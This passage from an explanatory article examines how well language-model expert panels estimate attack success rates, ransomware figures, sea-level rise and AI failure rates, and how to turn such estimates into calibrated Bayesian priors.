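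Nobody knows the true probability that an attack will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on quantities they could look up. They took the published success rates of AI agents on three security benchmarks, hid one agent's result, and asked the panel to estimate it from the others in a single round. The estimates by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average success rate. When they grouped the estimates by size, the average estimate in each group differed from the actual rate by 1.6 to 4.1 points.

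Some of the correlation on the BountyBench benchmark was easy to achieve because its three types of task have very different success rates. For GPT-5.1, the correlation was 0.97 overall but only about 0.71 within task types.

The models might also have memorized the answers. To check, Lorenz and Fritz asked them for the Cybench results without showing them any other results. The errors were 13 to 19 points, about three to four times larger, so the models weren't simply reciting memorized answers. For agents whose results came out after the models' training data ended, the errors were only slightly larger than before.

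Most of the accuracy came from the agents' names. With the names and the benchmark hidden, the correlations on Cybench and on the third benchmark, CyberGym, fell below zero. A language model can use information in its training data about which older models are stronger, but it has no such information about an unreleased model. The largest error on CyberGym was for the agent that outperformed all the others, as a new flagship model usually does.

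The panelists' ranges did much worse than their best guesses, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as calibrated intervals. A developer could therefore center a prior on such a panel's best guesses, but would have to set its width from the panel's past errors.

The comparison with human panels is harder to interpret. On the five Cybench tasks, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5.0 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human groups differed by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 was closer to Group A than Group B was. These differences don't show whether Group A was right.

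In the ransomware study, both models were close to the human medians for probabilities but not always for quantities. At the highest capability level, people estimated 30 groups of attackers making 400 attempts each per year, GPT-5.1 estimated 27 making 310, and Claude estimated 175 making 900. Multiplying each pair gives about 12,000, 8,400 and 158,000 attempts a year, so Claude's total is 13 times the human one. Claude was also well above the people in the Cybench study, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was well below them in the earlier ransomware comparison, so a developer could not correct the estimates by subtracting a fixed bias.

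Lorenz and Fritz also reran a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, both models gave a median of about 65 mm, roughly half the human panel's 120 mm. Adding observations from after the original study lowered GPT-5.1's estimates by 11% to 28%. Being able to rerun a panel with different information is useful for building priors, because people can't forget a test result they have seen. A developer can ask a language-model panel for a failure rate without the red-team count in the briefing, then ask a fresh copy with the count included.

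### Shared training, shared mistakes

Five personas running on one model are worth much less than five independent experts. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, and the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points. After the second round, which introduced no new evidence, the difference between personas had fallen to 0.5 points, but the difference between models had fallen only to 4.4. If the errors of five panelists have a correlation of 0.9, then by the design-effect formula from earlier, the panel is worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent experts.

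Combining models from different companies should help, but different models can make the same mistake. According to the briefing for the ransomware study, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The panels were supposed to estimate the amount paid by those who pay, and the human panel did. In both language-model panels, four of the five personas started from $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000.

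The discussion round made this worse. The one Claude persona that had started from $550,000 saw in the summary that it was an outlier and cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000. Lorenz and Fritz might not have looked for the cause without a human panel for comparison. They found it by reading the models' private reasoning, because Claude's written explanations didn't mention the calculation. When they reworded the question, every persona started within 6% of $550,000.

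They recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the differences between base models, since the final spread is too small. Seed questions are another option. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to a group of language models and reports that this gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but became fragile when unreliable ones were added. Seed questions can only shift weight from worse models to better ones, so they don't help when all the models misinterpret the question in the same way.

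### The missing test on deployed failure rates

None of these AI studies asked experts for a deployed failure rate and then compared the answer with production counts. The cyberattack studies estimate misuse risk, which depends on what criminals do as well as on the model, and they assume that attackers have already bypassed its safeguards. The benchmark part of *Scalable Delphi* has known answers, but they are test scores. The comparisons with real traffic by OpenAI's researchers, described earlier, tested simulations and benchmarks, not human judgment.

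For misuse, Murray and colleagues explain in their methodology paper that there is too little data on realized harm to check such models. That limit doesn't apply to ordinary failures, such as harassing or dishonest replies, that a company already counts. Before a release, the company could ask a panel for a median and a 90% range for the failure rate in each of 20 categories, then count the failures a month later. Good 90% ranges should contain about 18 of the 20 observed rates. The medians would also have to be more accurate than an earlier model's rates, and reusing GPT-5.2's deployed rates for GPT-5.4 gave a median error of only a factor of 1.5. Because rates in different categories tend to rise and fall together, the company would need several releases before it could trust the result.

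### False precision

An elicited number can look like a measurement. The 58% in the Cybench study comes from five people, and none of them believed it. The problem is more serious when the number becomes a Bayesian prior, because the prior is then weighed against real data. Expert A in the previous section gave a range of 1 to 25 failures per million, which became a Beta(0.62, 77,000) prior. That prior counts as much as 77,000 observed replies, although nobody had observed any. If the first 100,000 real replies contain 10 failures, or 100 per million, the updated mean is only 60 per million because the prior lowers it.

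One reply is that a company has to decide about the release anyway, and its decision implies some view of the failure rate. Stating that view as a number lets others check it. Murray and colleagues note that a word like "significantly" is hard to prove wrong, whereas a forecast of a tenfold increase in damage can clearly turn out wrong. Numbers also show where people disagree. If the two Cybench groups had given their estimates only in words, both might have said that AI gives attackers "some help", and readers would not have known that one group meant 38% and the other 72%.

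This reply justifies asking for numbers, but not trusting them as much as their ranges suggest. The rare-disease primer calls elicitation the best option for building a prior when there are no earlier data. AI developers often do have earlier data on common failures, from the previous model. They need experts most where such data are missing, for example with a new product feature or a new kind of attack, but experts have also had the least chance to learn from past mistakes there.

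A developer can remove some of the false precision by widening each range to match the expert's record. Suppose expert A's 90% ranges contain the truth for only 65% of seed questions. On the log scale, a true 90% range has to be 1.645 / 0.935 = 1.76 times as wide. The range of 1 to 25 per million becomes 0.3 to 85. The mean rises from 8.1 to 22 per million, and the matching Beta prior carries only as much weight as about 2,500 replies. After the same 10 failures in 100,000 replies, the updated mean is 98 per million, which is determined almost entirely by the data.

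The correction depends on the 65% hit rate, which has to come from questions like the real one. An expert's accuracy on questions about starfish or ice sheets is weak evidence of their accuracy on questions about harassing replies. A company that elicits a prior before each release and keeps the answers would have its own hit rate after a few releases, and this would take a few hours of its experts' time.
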